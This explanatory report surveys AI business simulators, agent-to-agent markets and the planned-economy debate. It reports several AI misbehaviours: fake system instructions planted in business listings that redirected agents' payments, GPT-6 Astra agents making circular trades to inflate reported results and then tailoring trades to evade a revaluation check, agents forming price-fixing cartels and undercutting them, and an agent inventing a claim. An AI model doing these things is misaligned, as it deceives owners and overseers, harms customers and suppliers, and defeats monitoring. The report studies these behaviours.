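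In an invented example, NovaMind has 1,000 customers who each pay $25 a month, and it spends $8 a month on computing and support for each. It earns 1,000 × (25 − 8) = $17,000 a month. The agent then cuts the price to $20, which attracts people who had thought the product too expensive, and the company grows to 1,500 customers. It now earns 1,500 × (20 − 8) = $18,000 a month, so the cut looks like a success.

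But the servers can handle only 1,200 customers. The product slows down, outages become more likely and support requests pile up. More server capacity might cost $4,000 a month, which would bring profit down to $14,000, less than before the cut. If the agent does nothing, quality falls for everyone, including the original 1,000 customers. If 600 people then cancel at the next bill, profit drops to 900 × $12 = $10,800.

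Raising the price back to $25 would not quickly repair the damage. Unhappy customers lower the company's reputation, and in the simulator a worse reputation means each dollar of advertising brings in fewer new customers. The agent may also misread what happened, because a competitor's new product could have caused the same wave of cancellations.

### Results of the July 2026 version

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. These are some of the results in the version of July 2026:

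| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Only three of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched the baseline, a short list of fixed rules. Four models went bankrupt in every run. Three others never went bankrupt, but even their best runs lost between 63% and 96% of the starting money.

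Ranking models by their best run overstates how well erratic models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in two of its three runs. Its average is about $3.8 million if those two runs count as zero. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in a run but did not keep its gains.

The simulator used the same random seed for every run, so events such as the arrival order of new customer groups are much the same each time. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from the models' own decisions, though a small early difference can grow over 500 days. Using one seed also means that all the scores, including the baseline's, come from one version of the market, and a strategy that suits this version might do badly in another.

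The stronger models behaved more like competent managers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 spent a larger share of their advertising money on the best channel for each customer group than random choice would have, while the three weaker models in the comparison spent a smaller share. The two Claude models also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors copy more slowly, while Grok 4.20 put in 11%.

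Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version of the simulation, and every model they tested finished with less than its starting cash. They take this as a sign that models are weak even at short-term coordination, but the losses may reflect that a company with no customers has to spend before it can earn. In the full-length simulation, Claude Fable 5's best run was down to about $626,000 on day 30 but ended with $12.63 million.

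### The rule-based baseline

The baseline follows a short set of rules and uses no language model. It sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It aims at one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on product improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It spends another $200 a day on general development, and 5 cents a day per customer on support, with a minimum of $100. Once a week it adjusts server capacity by at most one size, aiming for recent demand to use about 80% of it. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all spending on development and advertising. It ignores large business customers, social media and market research.

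The winning rules benefited from their designers' knowledge of the simulator in at least three ways. First, the rules always advertise on the best channel for their customer group, taken from the simulator's own table, while the agents have to discover the best channel from noisy sales data. Second, the designers tried 24 combinations of prices, customer groups, spending levels and cash limits, and reported the best. They used the same random seed for these trials as for testing the models, so the winning rules were in effect chosen using the test itself. Third, the designers knew which decisions mattered, for instance that improvements for one group are harder to copy.

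So the comparison does not show that a simple rule would beat these models in an unfamiliar market. Chen and colleagues report results only for the winning combination and one that tied with it, so it is unclear whether a typical sensible guess would have beaten Claude Fable 5 or gone bankrupt. A fairer test would hide the advertising table from both the rules and the models, choose the rules on some seeds, and compare them with the models on others.

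The baseline is still useful because it shows that NovaMind can make a lot of money with an ordinary strategy, which nobody has shown about Andon Labs' gift shop. It also suggests that success here doesn't require constant adjustment. An agent could have written the same rules as a program in the first week, but it would have had to find the right customer group and stick to the plan through months of bad news.

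Chen and colleagues also estimate that a perfect manager could finish with about $2.2 billion, far more than any result so far. They describe this as a rough calculation, not a strategy that anyone has carried out. It deserves little weight because it assumes the company starts ten research projects on day one at a total cost of $9.2 million, when it has only $1 million.

### Why press reports from June differ

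June press reports on an earlier version of CEO-Bench made the models look much better. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million in its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 reached $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 reached $21.3 million. All three beat the baseline, which Blogspan's *CEO-Bench* put at around $15.76 million, the same as in the July paper. These results suggest that the best models could outperform simple rules, which is the opposite of what the July paper suggests.

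In the June results, one of Claude Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests instead. These problems don't explain why GPT-5.5's best result fell from $21.3 million to $33,000. The July paper doesn't explain the change.

The baseline's unchanged score suggests that the core of the market stayed the same. But the baseline doesn't use business sales, market research, promotions or social media, so changes to those parts of the simulator would not have affected its score. The models may also have been lucky in June, since three runs are very few when results vary this much. Whatever the reason, a ranking that changes so much within weeks is a poor basis for choosing a model.

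### Vending-Bench 2, E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena

Other simulators test different parts of running a business. The table gives the best published result for three of them. For Vending-Bench 2, it gives the Claude Fable 5 result that Chen and colleagues cite for comparison.

| Simulator | Business | Starting money | Final money | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Software company, 500 days | $1 million | $12.63 million, Claude Fable 5 | Best of 3 |
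| Vending-Bench 2 | Vending machine, 365 days | $500 | About $5,700, Claude Fable 5 | Average of 5 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops, 365 days | ¥100,000 | ¥1,431,425, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 5 |
| Business Arena | Cross-border wholesale shop | $80,000 | $188,488, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of 10 |

In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, an agent keeps one vending machine stocked for a year. It finds suppliers and bargains with them by message, and some of them try to cheat it. The agent has fewer decisions to coordinate than in CEO-Bench, and once it has found good suppliers and products, it can keep earning by restocking. Claude Fable 5's balance grew fairly steadily after an unsettled start, whereas at NovaMind the model had to spend for weeks before the benefits appeared.

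*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites. About a quarter of the suppliers turn out to be frauds. The simulator also limits the manager's time. A working day has 600 minutes, and checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, opening a shop takes 60, and sending a message takes 30. The agent can therefore send at most 20 messages a day, so it has to decide what is worth finding out.

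GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, multiplying its money 14 times, but ranked 16th out of 18 models at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle on profit. In this market, high sales can evidently make up for being cheated fairly often.

Most models did not learn much from experience. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. A human buyer would normally remember last month's price and ask for a better one. The simulator deletes the oldest part of the conversation when it gets too long, so the agents could keep up to 20 notes to remember details such as past prices. Mona had a similar problem at the café in Stockholm.

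The top open model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, comes from the team that built the benchmark. Outsiders can check the model's result because the team has published the code.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Alibaba, adds international trade and legal requirements. The agent buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in several countries, with prices and delivery times taken from real Alibaba.com listings. It must get the right approvals before entering a market, or pay heavy fines. Pan, Lian and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each. About half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in every run.

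Some of the losses came from simple errors. Suppose a lamp costs a shop $10, delivery to either Canada or the United States costs $2, and the United States charges a $3 tariff. If the shop charges $14 in both countries, it earns $2 on each lamp sold in Canada and loses $1 on each lamp sold in the United States. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 set the same price for every country, and 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than the goods and delivery had cost. It also averaged nearly $52,000 in fines per run, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid none.

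Other agents recovered from bad decisions. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash by day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped the program it had been using, sold off the slow-moving goods, paused its advertising and made buyers pay for shipping and tariffs. These changes let the shop keep trading.

### The lack of a human baseline

Pan and colleagues compare the models with "human-designed strategies", which are programs that people wrote to run the shop. The best program finished with $436,195, about 2.3 times the best model's average. It estimates demand and the profit on each trade route, updates these estimates with each day's evidence, and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders.

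This program is a fairer opponent than CEO-Bench's baseline because it uses only information that the agents can also see. Several other programs with different strategies also beat most of the models. But the researchers who built the market also wrote the programs, so they knew which information was worth using. An experienced shopkeeper new to Business Arena might do much worse than $436,195.

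CEO-Bench has no human players either, so an owner can't use its results to choose between Claude Fable 5 and a person. If a few dozen experienced managers and a few dozen novices ran NovaMind, their scores could be compared with the models' scores. If the managers did no better than the novices, that would suggest that the simulator measures something other than management.

### Do the simulators measure skill at business?

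A high score might mean only that an agent is good at the simulator. Language models that play suppliers are an obvious weak point. Chen and colleagues point out that a simulated supplier in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. An agent could therefore score well by persuading the model to accept a deal that is bad for the supplier.

The newer simulators mostly prevent this. In CEO-Bench, customers decide by comparing price and quality according to a formula. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules set the supplier's price and determine whether it accepts an offer, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. The formula and fixed rules also make runs easier to compare.

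Using formulas to simulate customers makes the simulators less realistic in another way. Real customers talked Claudius and other shop agents into ruinous discounts and free credit. Customers who follow a formula never try this, so an agent that gives in to anyone who asks could still earn millions at NovaMind. E-Commerce Bench does include dishonest suppliers, but its most profitable model was among the worst at avoiding them, so its main score doesn't reveal this weakness either.

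Pan and colleagues directly tested whether shortcuts are profitable in Business Arena. For each of five parts of the business, they compared a sensible policy with one that neglected that part and one that misused it. The sensible policy did best in all five cases. For example, choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than buying only the cheapest goods, and setting prices that covered all costs earned $50,300 more than extreme mark-ups. This is good evidence that the shortcuts the researchers thought of don't work, but those were fairly crude, and an agent with thousands of actions may find some that do.

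The same tests show how much an agent's ranking depends on how the simulator rewards each part of the business. Careful replies to customers were worth only $5,600, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could come first despite turning just 57% of customer inquiries into sales, while Claude Opus 4.8 converted 84% but did poorly overall. The order might be reversed in a business that depends on a few loyal customers.

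A fixed end date can distort behaviour too. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let all of NovaMind's customers go and had none left by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 had none from about the middle of its best run. This may maximise cash on day 500, but most owners would be alarmed if their manager closed the business. The simulator could discourage this by adding the value of the remaining customers to the score.

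All the simulators also leave out work that real companies must do. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing the product. CEO-Bench also omits security, fundraising and legal compliance. In Business Arena, one command changes a price or places an order, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test whether an agent could do the same on a live website.

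GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how large the gap between simulated and real businesses can be. At the simulated company NovaMind, it could buy advertising with one line of code, and it made over $10 million in its best run. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the same model could not find a way to advertise an iPhone app, so it could not use any skill it had at choosing the best advertising channel.

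Chen and colleagues also found that the software around a model affects its score. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at NovaMind when they worked through Claude Code and Codex, two popular programs for coding agents, than through the researchers' own simple set-up. The models took far fewer actions per simulated day in those programs, perhaps because the programs instruct them to behave like a software engineer. A low score may therefore be due to the set-up as much as to the model.

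The simulators show some sign of measuring a shared ability. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in E-Commerce Bench, second in CEO-Bench and was among the stronger models in Business Arena, although different teams built the three markets. That ability could be business judgement, or it could be skill at writing programs and keeping track of data, which all three markets reward. Researchers could separate the two by giving several models similar real shops to run and checking whether the models that did best in the simulators also did best in the shops. Neither CEO-Bench nor Business Arena reports such a test, or any results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better than the models discussed here.

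## Markets in which AI agents trade with each other

In a market of agents, the customers, suppliers and competitors are all language models working for different owners, unlike the simulated customers at NovaMind, which follow a formula. No single agent runs the market as a whole. Since late 2025, researchers have tested whether general-purpose agents can make sensible deals with each other without a person approving them. One test used real goods, and the rest were simulations.

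### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in second-hand goods that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals in plain language on Slack, and their owners could not step in.

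The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he had, so the interview had evidently captured his taste but not what he already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when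 Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

Opening prices seem to explain part of the gap. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated camera sales, where higher opening prices from sellers led to higher final prices. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen.

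The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. Participants ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest preference, and someone might sensibly care more about getting a book they wanted than about saving $3. These participants could at least compare runs, whereas a seller in an ordinary market who gets $38 for a bike never learns that another agent would have got $65.

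The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic supplied the money. None of the agents worked for someone trying to cheat.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft that includes cheats. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers look for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. For example, a customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, asks businesses about prices and facilities, receives offers and pays for one.

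A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement. The simulator sets that value at twice the average price of the items, then subtracts the price paid to get the customer's gain or loss. If flautas cost $11 on average, a meal that meets every requirement is worth $22, and buying it for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. If the customer required live music, buying the flautas for $8 at a restaurant without it leaves the customer $8 worse off. Bansal and colleagues add up these amounts for all customers and compare the total with the best one possible.

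GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when the agents received the three best-matching businesses for each request. The commercial models did worse when they had to search for themselves, but they still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored facilities. Talking to the businesses therefore helped, because that was how the agents learned about facilities.

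Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and by about two thirds with Claude Sonnet 4 (from 1,800 to 600, according to Microsoft's figures). Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

The most likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. When the researchers had three businesses make offers, the first won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the third hardly ever won. The first offer is probably a good one if an agent contacts three well-chosen restaurants, but if it contacts a hundred, the first offer comes from whichever is fastest. A business would then gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. A market could counter this by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering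 them together in random order.

Some businesses also lied in their descriptions, such as by claiming a Michelin listing, or inserted fake system instructions for customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often redirected all of these models' payments to the dishonest business.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no rerun with newer ones appears to be public. More recent work suggests that the problems persist. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favour options presented first, and *PriceBench* (2026) measures a model's preferences only if the model first passes a test for such order effects. *Toolflation* (2026) examines markets where coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among software tools. It concludes that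 sellers' agents distort these markets by tailoring their descriptions to AI buyers without being asked to.

### CoffeeBench

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests longer trading relationships than Magentic Marketplace, where each customer makes one purchase and businesses don't have to survive from month to month. It also uses much newer models. The simulator, from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, has two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. An agent runs each firm for 90 simulated days, starting with $7,000, and tries to maximise its profit. The agents negotiate prices, buy on credit, and must sell coffee before it goes stale. One farmer is cheaper but often delivers late or delivers less than ordered, which the other agents have to discover.

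Each tested model ran Roaster A, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table gives each firm's or group's profit in thousands of dollars, averaged over three runs.

| Roaster A's manager | Roaster A | Roaster B | Both farmers | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
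| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 27.9 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 35.1 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | −1.0 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
| Does nothing | −2.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 + 0.2 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

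The agents kept a three-stage supply chain working for three months without any person matching supply to demand. They could have been more efficient, since even the best result was about half of the $33,400 that Sugiura and colleagues estimate a roaster could earn under optimistic assumptions. The hand-written rules' results varied so much between runs that their middle ranking in the table means little.

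Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most profitable roaster, but all six firms together earned about $10,000 more when GPT-6 Astra was the roaster. That total leaves out consumers, so it could also rise because shoppers paid more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 a kilogram for unroasted coffee, compared with $5 to $7 for the others, and the farmers earned far less than they did when GPT-6 Astra was buying.

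### Performance targets and circular trades

Sugiura and colleagues also tested whether agents would inflate their results under pressure. In 30-day runs, they told the agents running both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had earned without a target. The researchers added that no other measure mattered and that the agents could choose their own methods. GPT-6 Astra ran Roaster A, and they varied the model running Roaster B.

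GPT-6 Astra proposed a circular trade between two coffee roasters so that both could record a sale. Each would sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with payment due in 90 days. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would be better off.

The same trick can inflate profit. With a profit target of $8,000, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each agent recorded a profit of nearly $12,000. The kilogram each had bought was recorded as stock worth $12,000, which the simulator counts as an expense only when the firm sells it. One roaster turned down real orders because filling them would have used up the expensive kilogram. The trick mostly stopped working when the researchers revalued stock at market prices at the end of the run.

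| Roaster B | Revenue target | Profit target, no revaluation | Profit target, revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table shows how many runs included a circular trade at an inflated price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused to make such trades every time, saying they had no economic substance.

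The agents arranged sales whose only purpose was to make the accounts misleading, which auditors of human firms treat as a standard warning sign of fraud. The sales really took place in the simulator, so no entries were forged. The instructions practically invited this behavior, and three runs per pairing are too few to give a reliable rate. Without a target, no tested model messaged the rival roaster. Adding one sentence to the revenue instructions, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, also eliminated the inflated trades in all three runs. The agents then sold coffee below cost to raise revenue, but on average still missed the target.

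### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs puts several agents in charge of competing vending machines at one location. The agents can email, trade with and pay each other. They make explicit price agreements, unlike the pricing programs that kept prices high in simulated markets without exchanging messages. Competition law clearly forbids such agreements between human firms. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World.

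An agent can also propose a price agreement and then undercut the others. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a July 2026 round in which the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14. If customers bought 300 bottles and always chose the cheapest seller, three agents charging $2.15 would split the sales and earn $65 each (100 × $0.65), while an agent that charged a cent less than the others would sell all 300 and earn $192 (300 × $0.64). GPT-5.6 Sol finished the round first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200 (balances from TechFeed). One round is not enough to tell whether breaking the agreement decided the order.

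Some AI models fix prices more readily than others. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations.

### Lower transaction costs and unequal gains

The economic case for agent markets is that they make small trades worthwhile. Suppose a jacket is worth $5 to its owner and $20 to a colleague. A sale would make them $15 better off in total, but if finding each other and agreeing on a price takes an hour that they value at $25, they won't bother. An agent could do both after interviewing the owner once about their whole wardrobe. Project Deal supports this argument because its agents sold goods at a median price of $12, though it had no comparison group of employees selling things themselves.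 Magentic Marketplace also supports it, because agents asked for and got information that a customer would otherwise have had to phone several restaurants to learn.

Some of the saving may come from shifting work to other people. An agent can send offers almost for free, but someone has to read them, as the job seekers and software makers emailed by Bottleneck Labs' agents had to. If every recipient also uses an agent, reading the offers takes computing power instead of people's time, but the recipient's agent still has to choose well from a longer list.

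The case against these markets is that the better-equipped side takes more of the gains, and CoffeeBench provides stronger evidence for this than Project Deal does. In the first row of its results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran both roasters. Roaster A used the highest reasoning setting, which lets the model work on a problem for longer, and Roaster B used the default, the next most expensive setting. Roaster A earned $15,900 and Roaster B earned $2,200. Roaster A has an advantage even when the settings are equal, but a much smaller one. A firm could therefore fall behind a competitor that uses the same model but pays for more computing.

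Stronger models also gain the most from facing weaker opponents. In 30-day runs, Sugiura and colleagues had each tested model run Roaster A and switched the other five firms to a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash. GPT-6 Astra's profit rose from about $3,000 to $7,400, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from $4,300 to $7,900. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro earned hardly any more than before.

These gaps would probably be smaller in a market with more firms. Each CoffeeBench farmer has only two roasters to sell to, so a tough buyer can push the price down far. With twenty roasters, the farmer could ignore a low offer. Posted prices would help too, because weak agents wouldn't have to negotiate. But they would remove some of the tailored deals that make agent markets attractive.

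### What a market needs besides capable agents

All of these experiments supplied institutions that a real market would have to build, so the results show how agents trade when those institutions already work. In CoffeeBench, the simulator keeps accurate accounts, charges late fees, collects debts that are more than 30 days overdue, accepts returns within 14 days and declares firms bankrupt. In Project Deal, colleagues handed over goods in person and Anthropic settled the payments.

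An agent first needs to know whom it is dealing with. In Vending-Bench Arena, the agents used human pseudonyms, which hid the model running each vending machine. In an open market, an owner whose agent cheats could delete it and return under a new name, or run fifty agents that recommend one another. A reputation is useful only if it attaches to a person or company that is harder to replace than software.

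Payment requires proof that the agent's owner authorised the purchase. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for this. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop the protocol. A signature can show that a café owner allowed an agent to spend $2,000 on chairs, but not that the chairs were a good choice or that the seller's description didn't manipulate the agent into buying them.

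Enforcement means making the seller deliver and the buyer pay. A market can hold the buyer's money until the chairs arrive, but an agent has no property of its own, so any compensation has to come from its owner. If the chairs arrive broken, someone also has to decide who is at fault. Unlike most spoken deals, the agents' messages leave a complete record of what each side promised. But agents also make things up. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed to have just moved house. If an agent invented a claim about the goods, a court or arbitrator would have to decide whether its owner is bound by it. According to Anthropic, the legal framework for agents that trade on people's behalf doesn't exist yet.

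The trading rules may be the easier part of these markets to design. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies markets where models bid for the right to answer a user's request. In its simulations, a simple auction in which the winner pays its own bid often achieved most of the possible benefit, particularly when the competing models were about equally capable.

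Settling disputes also does nothing about price-fixing or circular trades, because both parties are happy with the deal and neither will complain. Somebody has to monitor the whole market, and agents can tailor their trades to the monitor's rules. CoffeeBench's revaluation ignores trades between firms that have also traded in the opposite direction, and it caps the price of each item. In response, two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling their best coffee to retailers near the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

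## Planning a whole economy by computer

When people or agents trade, nobody decides how much steel or bread the whole economy should make. A planned economy would replace their separate deals with a single plan covering every factory. Economists have argued about whether this could work since 1920, in the socialist calculation debate. Computers have weakened some objections to planning, but others have little to do with computing power.

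### Mises on the price of machines and materials

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine. Its citizens could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have prices. But nobody would buy or sell blast furnaces, coal or machine tools, so these would have no prices.

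Mises's main example is a new railway. It would make some transport cheaper, but building it takes iron, coal, machines and labour. A private company can express the savings and the costs in money and compare them. A socialist state has only a list of tonnes and hours, which it cannot add together. Mises accepted that the state could decide whether it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but not that it could find the most economical way to produce either one. He thought that having a state coal company bill a state iron company would not help, because real prices form only between separate owners.

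The one exception Mises allowed was an economy in which nothing ever changed, because the state could then keep repeating whatever the market economy had last done. Much of the later debate is about how quickly economic conditions change and who learns of the changes first.

### Lange's planning board and Hayek's reply

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his 1990 introduction to Mises's essay. Consumer goods are sold in a free market, while the board sets the price of every input. Managers must keep costs as low as possible and expand production until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.

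Suppose the board prices steel at 100 a tonne, and factories order 12 million tonnes while the mills offer 10 million. The board raises the price to 110, and orders fall while output rises. If steel then piles up, the board lowers the price a little. It doesn't need to know what caused the shortage. Lange expected two advantages over a real market: nobody would earn income from owning capital, and short-lived changes of opinion would not sway long-term investment.

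Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, thought Lange had misunderstood the problem. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that no one person has all the data a planner would need. Gogoll (2026) summarises the reasons in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*. The knowledge is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, and it is often tacit, meaning people use it but cannot write it down. It also changes quickly, so a report may be out of date by the time it reaches the planner.

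Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin. Most never learn why the price rose, and they don't need to. Lange's board could also raise the price of tin, but only after the shortage had shown up in its reports, and it would have to do the same for every other input. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in his foreword to Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices.

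### A plan for two industries

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, is the simplest way to calculate a plan. It starts from what each industry uses up. Suppose an economy makes two goods. A unit of good 1 uses 0.2 units of good 1 and 0.4 of good 2. A unit of good 2 uses 0.3 units of good 1 and 0.1 of good 2. Households want 60 units of good 1 and 30 of good 2. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the total amounts to produce, then

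*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 60

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 30

The solution is 105 units of good 1 and 80 of good 2.

| | Used to make good 1 | Used to make good 2 | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | 21 | 24 | 60 | 105 |
| Good 2 | 42 | 8 | 30 | 80 |

With *n* goods, planners write the same equations as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* is total output, *A* is the table of input requirements and *d* is final demand. A computer can solve them in rounds. Making 60 and 30 units of the two goods requires inputs of 21 and 27. Making those inputs requires another 12.3 and 11.1, and the next round adds 5.8 and 6.0. Each round is about half the size of the one before, so the totals soon approach 105 and 80.

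Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, based their case for planning on this method in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They proposed detailed plans in physical units, with hours of labour as the unit of account. If a unit of good 1 takes 1.6 hours of direct work and a unit of good 2 takes 0.9, they take 3 hours and 2 hours once the work that went into their inputs is included. Household demand then takes 60 × 3 + 30 × 2 = 240 hours to meet, the same as the direct work in all the output, 105 × 1.6 + 80 × 0.9. Labour hours give planners the common unit that Mises said they would lack. Consumers would pay with credits for hours worked, and planners would make more of any good that sold for more hours than it took to produce.

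Mises had already rejected labour time as a unit of economic calculation in 1920. In his example, two products each take ten hours in total, but one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material. Counting only hours makes them equally expensive. He also pointed out that an hour of skilled work differs from an hour of unskilled work, and that the exchange rate between them comes from a market.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a better answer to the problem of scarce materials. His method, linear programming, picks the plan that scores highest on a chosen goal without exceeding any limit. The calculation also produces a "shadow price" for each scarce input, which is how much the score would rise if planners had one more unit. The €60 price of electricity inside the congested city in the earlier grid example came from this kind of calculation. So a computer can put prices on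 coal and furnaces that nobody trades, which is a strong reply to Mises. But those prices will be misleading if the data are wrong or the goal is badly chosen.

Planners face four obstacles in using this arithmetic to run an economy. They have to compute the plan, gather the information for it, get truthful reports from people who may gain by lying, and choose its goal.

### Computing the plan

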